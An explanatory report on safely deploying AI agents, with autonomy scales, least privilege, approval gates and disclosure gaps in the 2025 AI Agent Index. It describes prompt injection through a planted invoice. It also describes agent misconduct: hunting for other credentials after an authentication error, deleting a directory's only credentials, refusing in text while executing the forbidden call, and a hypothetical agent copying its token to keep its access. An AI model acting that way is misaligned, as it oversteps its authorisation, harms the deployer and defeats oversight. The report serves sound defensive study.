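# Deploying AI agents without adequate safety evaluation: autonomy levels, privilege separation and approval gates

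## What a deployed AI agent is and how it can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the tools connected to it. Organisations use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update records and move money. The organisation that puts an agent to work is called its deployer, to distinguish it from the developer that built it. A deployer can switch on an agent before anyone has tested how it behaves, with its particular tools, when something goes wrong. The deployer's controls in that case include limits on what the agent does unasked, limits on its permissions, and rules about who approves its actions.

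Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a working test under which an agent must operate with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, cope with under-specified instructions, and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most for harm. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

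### The parts of an agent and its loop

An agent that pays a company's invoices is built around a language model, which only turns text into text. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or the harness in many papers), supplies standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and rules about which actions may run. The tools let the agent search the accounts mailbox, look up a supplier and create a payment. They use credentials, in this case a mailbox login and a token for the company's bank. The model may never see the token, but every payment it proposes runs with the token's rights.

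*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI agent as a system S = (M, H, E), consisting of a model, a harness and an environment, that runs in a loop. At turn t, the harness builds an observation oₜ from the environment's state sₜ and the history so far. The model returns text and, optionally, an action request aₜ. The harness checks the request and executes it if the rules allow. The environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁, from which the harness builds the next observation.

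Suppose a clerk types "pay this week's invoices". The scaffold combines that sentence with the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any stored notes, and passes them to the model. The model answers with a tool call, which is a proposed action with its arguments, in this case a search of the mailbox for messages since Monday. Nothing happens outside the model until the scaffold checks the call and runs the search with the mailbox login. The scaffold then adds the six messages it finds to the model's context. The model next proposes looking up the first supplier, receives the account number on file, and proposes a payment of €4,200 to that account. When the scaffold executes this call, the bank moves the money, and the model cannot reverse the payment with a later message. The bank's confirmation returns to the model as text. The loop continues until the model stops proposing calls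 and writes that it has paid all six invoices.

A deployer can put an approval gate between the proposal and the execution to hold the payment until a person or a program allows it. Even with a gate, nothing guarantees that the model will treat only the clerk's words as an order, because the clerk's request, a supplier's email and the bank's reply all reach it as text.

### Capability, autonomy, privilege and oversight

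Capability is what the agent can do, such as read a scanned invoice, match it to an order and fill in a payment. Autonomy is what it does without asking. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Privilege is what the agent's credentials permit. Oversight depends on who can see what the agent is doing and who can stop it.

People often adjust one of these and believe they have adjusted another. For example, the company's instructions might tell the invoice agent to ask before paying more than €1,000, while its bank token allows payments of up to €50,000 to any account. The agent's autonomy is supposed to end at €1,000, but its privilege extends to €50,000, so the company relies on the model following its instructions for payments between those amounts. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how much such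 instructions affect what models do. It tested six frontier models in jailbreak scenarios with mock tools and varied only a suffix to the system prompt, which was absent, cautionary or encouraging of tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Instructions clearly have an effect, but a limit set at the bank holds whatever the model proposes. This is the reason for least privilege, the principle that a component holds only the rights its task needs.

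An agent can also have much autonomy and little privilege, for example if it works all night without being prompted but its access token only lets it save draft payments. Oversight can fail independently of both autonomy and privilege. A financial controller who reads the log each morning sees every payment, but too late to stop it because the money has already gone.

Capability needs to be separated most carefully from safety, because each can distort the measurement of the other. Bisconti and colleagues distinguish a capability failure, in which the agent calls the wrong tool or achieves no effective change, from a safety failure, in which it operates the environment competently and brings about a risky state. An agent that does nothing will pass a safety test that doesn't also check whether it can do the work. A competent agent is also not necessarily safe. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark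 for coding agents, includes tasks that measure only competence. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol, both running in the Codex scaffold, each passed 97.2% of these tasks, but their attack success rates, the share of attacks that achieved the intended harm, differed by 39.3 percentage points.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned goals.

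An overeager agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met an authentication error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The invoice agent would be overeager in the same way if the bank rejected its token and it used the finance director's login, found in an old email. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a problem of authorisation, not capability, because the agent can finish the job and still do damage. In one of its scenarios, a user asks for a tidy-up of a directory with five files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, including the only copy of a set of production credentials. A test of task completion would record this as a success, and *SNARE* (2026) observes the same problem in the established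 benchmarks for coding agents. In *SNARE*'s own trials, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to overeager behaviour, but the scenarios were designed to provoke it, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in everyday work.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets the facts wrong. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's code branch for its own. An invoice agent may pay the wrong supplier because two have almost the same name.

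Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an attacker might send a company a PDF invoice saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the record needs updating before payment. If the agent updates the record, the attacker has used the company's credentials without holding them. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern in 128 sandboxed cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a hostile instruction in a file, a message, an extension or the agent's stored memory. Across 14 combinations of model and scaffold, the attack succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, as judged by a grading model. The agents completed the user's task in 75.0% to 97.6% of runs, so a deployer who checked only that the task was done would have noticed little. Recognising the danger did not reliably prevent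 the attack. The model GLM-5.2, in the scaffold OpenClaw, identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9%.

A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own. The invoice agent would be misaligned if, without any task requiring it, it stored a second copy of its bank token so that nobody could withdraw its access. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this kind of misalignment in practice, but that it tested each new model for it. This is a developer's statement about its own models at one date, so it does not establish how agents in general behave.

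All four causes can lead to the same tool call, a payment to the wrong account. Anthropic concludes that blocking the action works whatever caused it. The list covers only cases where the user is honest. If an employee tells the invoice agent to pay a fake supplier, the danger is different, and preventing harm depends on whether the agent refuses.

### What a test of the model alone can reveal

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. For an agent, the grader can check both the transcript, which is the complete record of the run, including every tool call, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent is told to pay six invoices, its claim to have paid them is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the payments appear in the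 bank's ledger. Results also vary from run to run, so one clean run proves little. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Anthropic adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. An agent safety evaluation therefore tests the whole agent, including its scaffold and tools, for harmful or unauthorised behaviour.

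Developers also test the model alone, by giving it a prompt and reading the text it returns. Such a test is most likely to detect misaligned goals, because the model would have them wherever it ran, though a model may write one thing and do another. The test can also reveal part of the risk of prompt injection, since a tester can paste a poisoned invoice into the prompt and see whether the model follows it. The scaffold determines whether the poisoned text would reach the model in service and what the resulting call could do. The test reveals little about overeagerness, because the model has no files, credentials or tools to overreach with. It cannot reveal honest mistakes like the one with the invoice, because the two similar supplier names exist only in the deployer's database.

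### Why a safe model does not make a safe agent

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check for a refusal in text. A tool call is a separate output, so a model may refuse in text and still make the call. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in all six models they tested where the final text declined a request but the tool calls carried out the forbidden action. There were still 219 such cases with the cautionary suffix, out of roughly 4,500 jailbreak runs if the runs were split equally among the three suffix conditions.

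*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests, once in plain chat and once with tools, including one that initiates a wire transfer. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests but made an unsafe call every time it did. The prompts in the tool condition also named particular tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools available. One scoring rule, relevant to payments, marks a call as unsafe if the model leaves the approval-ticket field empty or fills it with a value such as "skip_approval". A scaffold has no approval gate if it accepts whatever the model writes in that field.

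The scaffold can also change how often a model gives harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a scaffold and then inside five scientific scaffolds. They sampled each request three times and counted an attack as successful if any of the three answers was harmful. Direct requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded 2% of the time without a scaffold, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Against GPT-5.5, an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request based on earlier answers, succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 38% to 60% with one. By contrast, STELLA kept the success rate of direct requests at or slightly below the bare model's, and CACTUS lowered the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 by 20 percentage points. Lee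 and colleagues do not know which component is responsible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested six models in three scaffolds, also can attribute any effect only to a scaffold as a whole, because each scaffold has its own internal prompts.

The spread is just as wide for harmless requests. Qu and colleagues ran their agents with the permission gate disabled and found that Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a scaffold that stops to ask before continuing. In injection tests by Bai and colleagues, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 12.6% of runs in one scaffold and 54.7% in another.

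Not every study finds that the scaffold matters more than the model. In *ActBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, changing the model altered attack success more than changing the scaffold did. With one fixed model, attacks still succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs on every scaffold tested. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) suggests that the model mainly affects whether the agent recognises a risk, while the scaffold determines whether it can explicitly end a risky workflow. Which matters more probably depends on the models and scaffolds a study includes. A deployer cannot infer how a particular model and scaffold will perform together from a score for either one alone.

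### The two error rates

Much of a deployer's protection consists of checks that allow or block an agent's proposed actions. A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A check that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much without the other. Benchmark graders also make both kinds of error. The rules that Gupta and colleagues used to detect forbidden actions produced false positives on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

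The false-negative rate is a share of the dangerous actions, while the false-positive rate is a share of the harmless ones. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 payments in a month, of which 10 are dangerous, and a check lets 2 of the 10 through while blocking 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is about 5%. Only 8 of the 58 payments it blocks are dangerous, so their reviewer sees mostly false alarms. Someone selling the check could divide the 2 misses by all 1,000 payments and advertise a miss rate of 0.2%, but that figure would mainly reflect how rare dangerous payments were that month.

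## Deciding how much the agent may do without a person

Before the invoice agent starts work, someone at the company has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person and what that person does. Scales of autonomy name the possible arrangements, and they are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operating undersea equipment. For AI agents, ARC adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

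### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another agent. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

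At L1 the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest an action, but it waits for approval before carrying it out. For example, it suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing a dataset.

At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and do the work, and the user can edit anything the agent produces or take over at any time. The agent drafts a plan for the research, and the user changes it, gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports it and the user decides to skip the article.

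An L3 agent plans and does most of the work, with the user as a consultant. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent removes the analysis from its plan. Later it asks which parts of the literature to explore further.

At L4 the user is an approver, who can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The agent then contacts the user only if it is stuck, needs a credential or is about to do something consequential. In a data analysis task, for example, it shows its plan without waiting for comments, picks the datasets itself, and asks for a key when an analysis tool requires one.

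At L5 the user is an observer who can read an activity log and use an emergency off switch. The agent turns the original request into a finished report and works around any obstacles.

L3 and L4 can look alike because the agent contacts the user at both, but it asks for different things. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas an L4 agent has already chosen a bullet-pointed format and asks for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user may approve requests without scrutiny, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this. They also leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. If the agent makes that judgement itself, it won't request approval for an action it wrongly classifies as harmless.

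### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy for a given set of capabilities and environment. They treat autonomy as separate from agency, which is what the agent's tools let it do. A highly capable agent operates at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator operates at a high level if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

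The argument is most convincing for lowering autonomy, since a developer can add an approval gate to any agent. It is less convincing for raising autonomy, because a weak agent without the gate will fail with nobody there to correct it. Safin and Balta (2026) similarly argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a task that needs human approval with one model may be safe to delegate fully to a stronger one. Capability therefore limits which levels are sensible, but it doesn't determine which one a deployer should choose.

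If autonomy is a choice, a developer can declare an agent's level of autonomy and someone else can check it. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read in the agent's metadata.

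A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, adding a tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. A deployer that connects new tools every month would have to renew the certificate often, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor changes. The certificate would also give little information about how much harm an agent could do. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent carries a similar risk to an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the L5 agent does alone.

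Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, which starts by running the agent on benchmark tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, the agent is rated L5. If not, the tester adds user approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches T, and the least involvement needed determines its level. This mixes how much autonomy the agent was designed to have with how capable it is. An agent that often fails alone would get a low level even if it had no approval gate to stop it from acting alone once deployed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes inspecting and scoring the code around the model without running the agent, which could reveal the missing gate and avoids the cost and risk of a live test. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

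### Scales based on accountability and reversibility

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scale that they developed at ExxonMobil. Their Allowed Autonomy Level grades how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept for an agent:

- At A1 a person invokes the agent for each bounded task and corrects its errors directly.
- At A2 the agent only advises, and people carry out the actions.
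- At A3 the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other way of limiting the damage.
- At A4 people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
- At A5 people set policies, and the agent makes operational decisions within them.

A separate scale, C1 to C5, grades what the agent can technically do and so caps the level it can receive. One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised job that reloads missing data could corrupt other systems. Another agent helps engineers interpret field reports. It could operate at A3, but the company restricts it to advice at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

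Safin and Balta keep the five user roles for autonomy and add five levels of agency. The agent works only from supplied text at agency L1, uses safe local tools at L2 and reads external sources at L3. At L4 it makes changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at L5 it makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover, because reversibility depends on the action itself. A deployer can, however, replace the action with a more reversible one. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent creates a provisional record, and a separate step makes it final.

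The scales can rank the same agent differently. The table applies them to three versions of the invoice agent.

| Version of the invoice agent | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy and agency (Safin and Balta) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays up to €1,000 unasked and requests approval above that | L4 | Autonomy L4, agency L5 | A4 |
| Requests approval for every payment | L4 | Autonomy L4, agency L5 | A3 |
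| Saves drafts all night without contacting anyone; a clerk checks and releases them at the bank | L5 | Autonomy L5, agency L4 | A3 |

The version that saves drafts has the most autonomy when judged by the user's role, although it cannot move money. The accountability scale puts the version that makes small payments without asking at the top, because those payments are irreversible and nobody approves them. The user's role also does not distinguish approving every payment from approving only large ones. A manager who reads "L4" in a proposal therefore needs to know which scale it comes from and which actions it covers.

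A deployment may also differ in practice from its design. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assigns tier T2 to deployments in which a person approves every material action, but only if the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive. The second version of the invoice agent would not qualify if the financial controller approved every request without reviewing it.

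Reversibility is hard to grade too. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and they treat these emails as reversible because the recipients can correct a misdirected item. Anthropic's study of agent use, described below, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable, so a deployer has to know who receives the emails before grading an email tool. Safin and Balta also classify an agent's rules for a funding database as easy to undo, but refer to the risk of "irreversible rule generation" when they compare their examples.

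### How much freedom users give an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much autonomy people gave agents when using the company's products between late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but could see only individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on its public API. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting it.

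Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent did not ask before acting. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic suggests that trust builds up steadily, but adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Heavy users may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

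Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The common reasons listed do not include preventing a dangerous action, although some corrections may have prevented one. Interrupting also does little to stop an action that takes a second, such as deleting a file.

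Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed.

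Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls on its API and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the real share is probably below 73%. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The irreversible calls amount to about 8,000 in the sample, and their share doesn't measure how bad the worst of them could be.

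The February figures describe Claude Code when it asked the user for approval by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans instead start in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

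### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on the longest turns, which lengthened smoothly. If capability alone set the limit, they should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic also found that its own staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

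Anthropic also compares the longest agent turns with an estimate by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and then the gap between the figures would not show that agents could work more independently than they do.

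Turn length is a doubtful measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics for engineering teams, examined Claude Code telemetry and found a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes. Some of the longest runs involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes. Jellyfish Research also found that the longest turns rose above 150 minutes when users first adopted the model Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. That looks less like the smooth trend that the overhang argument relies on.

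The internal results are better evidence, because they cover both task success and human involvement. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI developer are not typical users. More importantly, an agent can complete a task and still cause harm, as Qu and colleagues' tidy-up scenario showed. The overhang argument gives a deployer some reason to think that an agent could finish more work unattended, but no estimate of what it would damage in the process.

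### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. Their five-level scale ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model selects which path the program takes. At the third, it chooses tools and their arguments, and at the fourth, it decides whether the program continues. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

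The step to the top level of autonomy matters most to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block all communication with third parties. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and may create functions that nobody foresaw, including ones that get around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues consider how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that it can make agents more helpful and efficient, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They also recall an incident in 1980 when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

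Some supporters of full autonomy reply that artificial general intelligence would require it and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system.

The argument is based on a review of research, products and marketing, so it gives reasons why risk might rise with autonomy but doesn't measure how much. Which agents it applies to also depends on the definition of full autonomy. The scale's top level covers any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include a coding agent that asks permission before every script. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The invoice agent writes no code, so it never reaches the top level, even if it pays every bill without asking. Yet Mitchell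 and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By contrast, Lassiter and Bent describe full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and say that no such agents are in operation yet.

More autonomy does not always mean more risk, because risk also depends on privilege and the quality of oversight. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It needs no step-by-step supervision, but it can do little damage because it has read-only access to its sources. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that a more autonomous deployment tested to fail safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an unreliable human fallback.

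The case against full autonomy is strongest for actions that are irreversible and far-reaching, like the missile launch that the false alarm could have triggered. Even a long record of success cannot rule out one catastrophic failure, and a person's refusal may be the last chance to prevent it. These concerns don't apply to saving a draft payment, so a single autonomy level for the whole invoice agent would be too strict for its drafts or too lax for its payments.

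### Assigning a level to each action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every step of a long task. It also says wider autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". The procedure below combines this advice with the scales above. It is an untested proposal, and Safin and Balta, like Zheng and colleagues, leave the evaluation of their schemes to future work.

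1. List every action that the agent's credentials permit, including those its task does not need. Give the same tool more than one entry if the consequences differ. Paying a known supplier and paying a new account are separate actions.

2. For each action, establish who could undo it, how quickly and at what cost. Consider whether anyone would notice in time. ExxonMobil's data repairs are reversible, but a bad one could lower data quality without anyone noticing. Consider also what the agent could do next. A clerk can correct a supplier's bank details in seconds, but not after the agent has paid the next invoice to the wrong account.

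3. Work out the reach of the action, which is the most harm it could do and the number of people it could affect. Include repetition. A limit of €1,000 per payment does not protect the company much if the agent can make 200 payments of €900 in a night, for a total of €180,000.

4. Collect the evidence about this action, from tests of the whole agent with its actual scaffold and tools. A vendor's claim about the product isn't enough, and neither is a high score for completing tasks.

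5. Start at L1 and raise the level only as far as the answers justify. If an action remains too risky even at L1, remove it or redesign the agent, as Zheng and colleagues advise for applications that fail at their lowest level.

For the invoice agent, a company might arrive at these levels:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the invoice mailbox | Nothing changes, but the agent may read planted instructions | The contents of one mailbox | L5, with a log |
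| Save a draft payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | None until a clerk releases it | L5, with a log |
| Pay a known supplier up to €1,000 for an invoice that matches an order | Often not | Limited by a daily total set at the bank | L4, with approval for every payment until tests justify asking only about exceptions |
| Pay more than €1,000, or pay a new account | Often not | Up to €50,000 per payment | L4, with approval for every payment |
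| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | All later payments to that supplier | L1, with a clerk making the change after phoning the supplier |

The scaffold and the bank's permissions have to enforce these levels, since a model may not follow an instruction to ask a person first. They should also block any action missing from the table. If the company changes the model, the prompts or the tools, it needs to review the affected rows, for the same reason that an autonomy certificate would need renewing. A new tool may change the grade of an existing action. For example, if the agent gains the power to release drafts, a clerk may no longer see a saved payment before the money leaves.

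## Finding out what has been tested before deployment

A company about to deploy an agent can start by looking for tests that others have already run. Staufer and colleagues have done much of this search for 30 widely used products. Their *2025 AI Agent Index* records what was public about each product on 31 December 2025, including any safety tests. They revised the figures in May 2026, so press accounts from earlier that year give some different numbers.

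### How Staufer and colleagues built the Index

Staufer and colleagues asked three AI systems with web search to suggest agents, which produced 95 candidates. A product qualified if it met their working test for an agent, was prominent, and was practical to study. It counted as prominent if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and general-purpose. The last condition excluded agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents, but Claude Code qualified because people can use it for other work.

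The final 30 are 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents that operate web pages or a whole device, and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their own work. The invoice agent would most likely come from an enterprise platform.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents. Each researcher took the same fields for every agent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how any agent behaved. They wrote "None found" where they found no information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. In December 2025 they sent the drafts to the developers and gave them four weeks to make corrections. About 23% responded in some form, but only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments.

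The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. It covered 67 agents, chosen by broader criteria, and the new edition keeps only nine of its fields unchanged. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether developers have become more open.

### Autonomy before and after launch

Staufer and colleagues graded each agent on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. They placed chat agents mostly at L1 to L3, because these agents carry out a set of actions in response to a prompt and then wait for the next one. Some go higher. Claude Code, for example, reaches L4 when the user turns on automatic approval.

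Browser agents operate at L4 to L5. Once a user gives a task to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, they have little opportunity to redirect it before it finishes.

Enterprise agents operate at autonomy levels L1 to L2 during design and L3 to L5 once deployed. During design, a person chooses the triggers, tools and guardrails, usually on a visual canvas. After launch, a new email or a database change can start the agent with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents often run this way, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx. A buyer who watches a demonstration of the design tool sees a person making every decision, so the demonstration is a poor guide to what the agent will do when it runs unattended.

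Agents also differ in how they can be stopped. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. For four that can act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option. Some enterprise platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A company that wanted to stop its invoice agent there might also have to stop the agent answering its customers.

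### What developers disclose about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

The total is a rough measure, because the eight fields include capability benchmarks and known incidents. A missing benchmark score isn't a missing safety test, and an empty incident field may be good news. The counts for individual fields are more useful to a deployer:

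- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer discloses no internal safety results.
- For 23, there is no information about testing by a third party.
- For 9, the developer documents no guardrails.
- Only 9 have a documented sandbox or virtual machine to contain them.

Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in the AI Agent Index, only four have any published safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents, according to the index's *Further Details* page.

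These four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues report that each has an agent-specific system card. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found, and an agent-specific one covers the agent rather than only the model inside it.

Four is probably too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only two products, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card. The entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. That section is relevant to agents, but a deployer would still need to know whether Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Code's own scaffold.

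The figures for outside testing are also inconsistent. If 23 agents have no information, seven should have some, but the paper names only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) with documented third-party tests. It leaves out ChatGPT Agent, whose own entry lists an outside tester. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall finding, but it is a reason to read a product's own entry instead of relying on the totals.

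Older counts still circulate. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, whereas the revision has 227. The Cambridge article also reported that browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64%, just ahead of enterprise agents at 63%. In the revised figures, enterprise agents are the worst documented.

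### What an empty field can and cannot show

The Index measures disclosure, so "None found" does not prove that nobody ran a test. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations and documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five Chinese products, but warn that the developers of the others may not document their compliance publicly.

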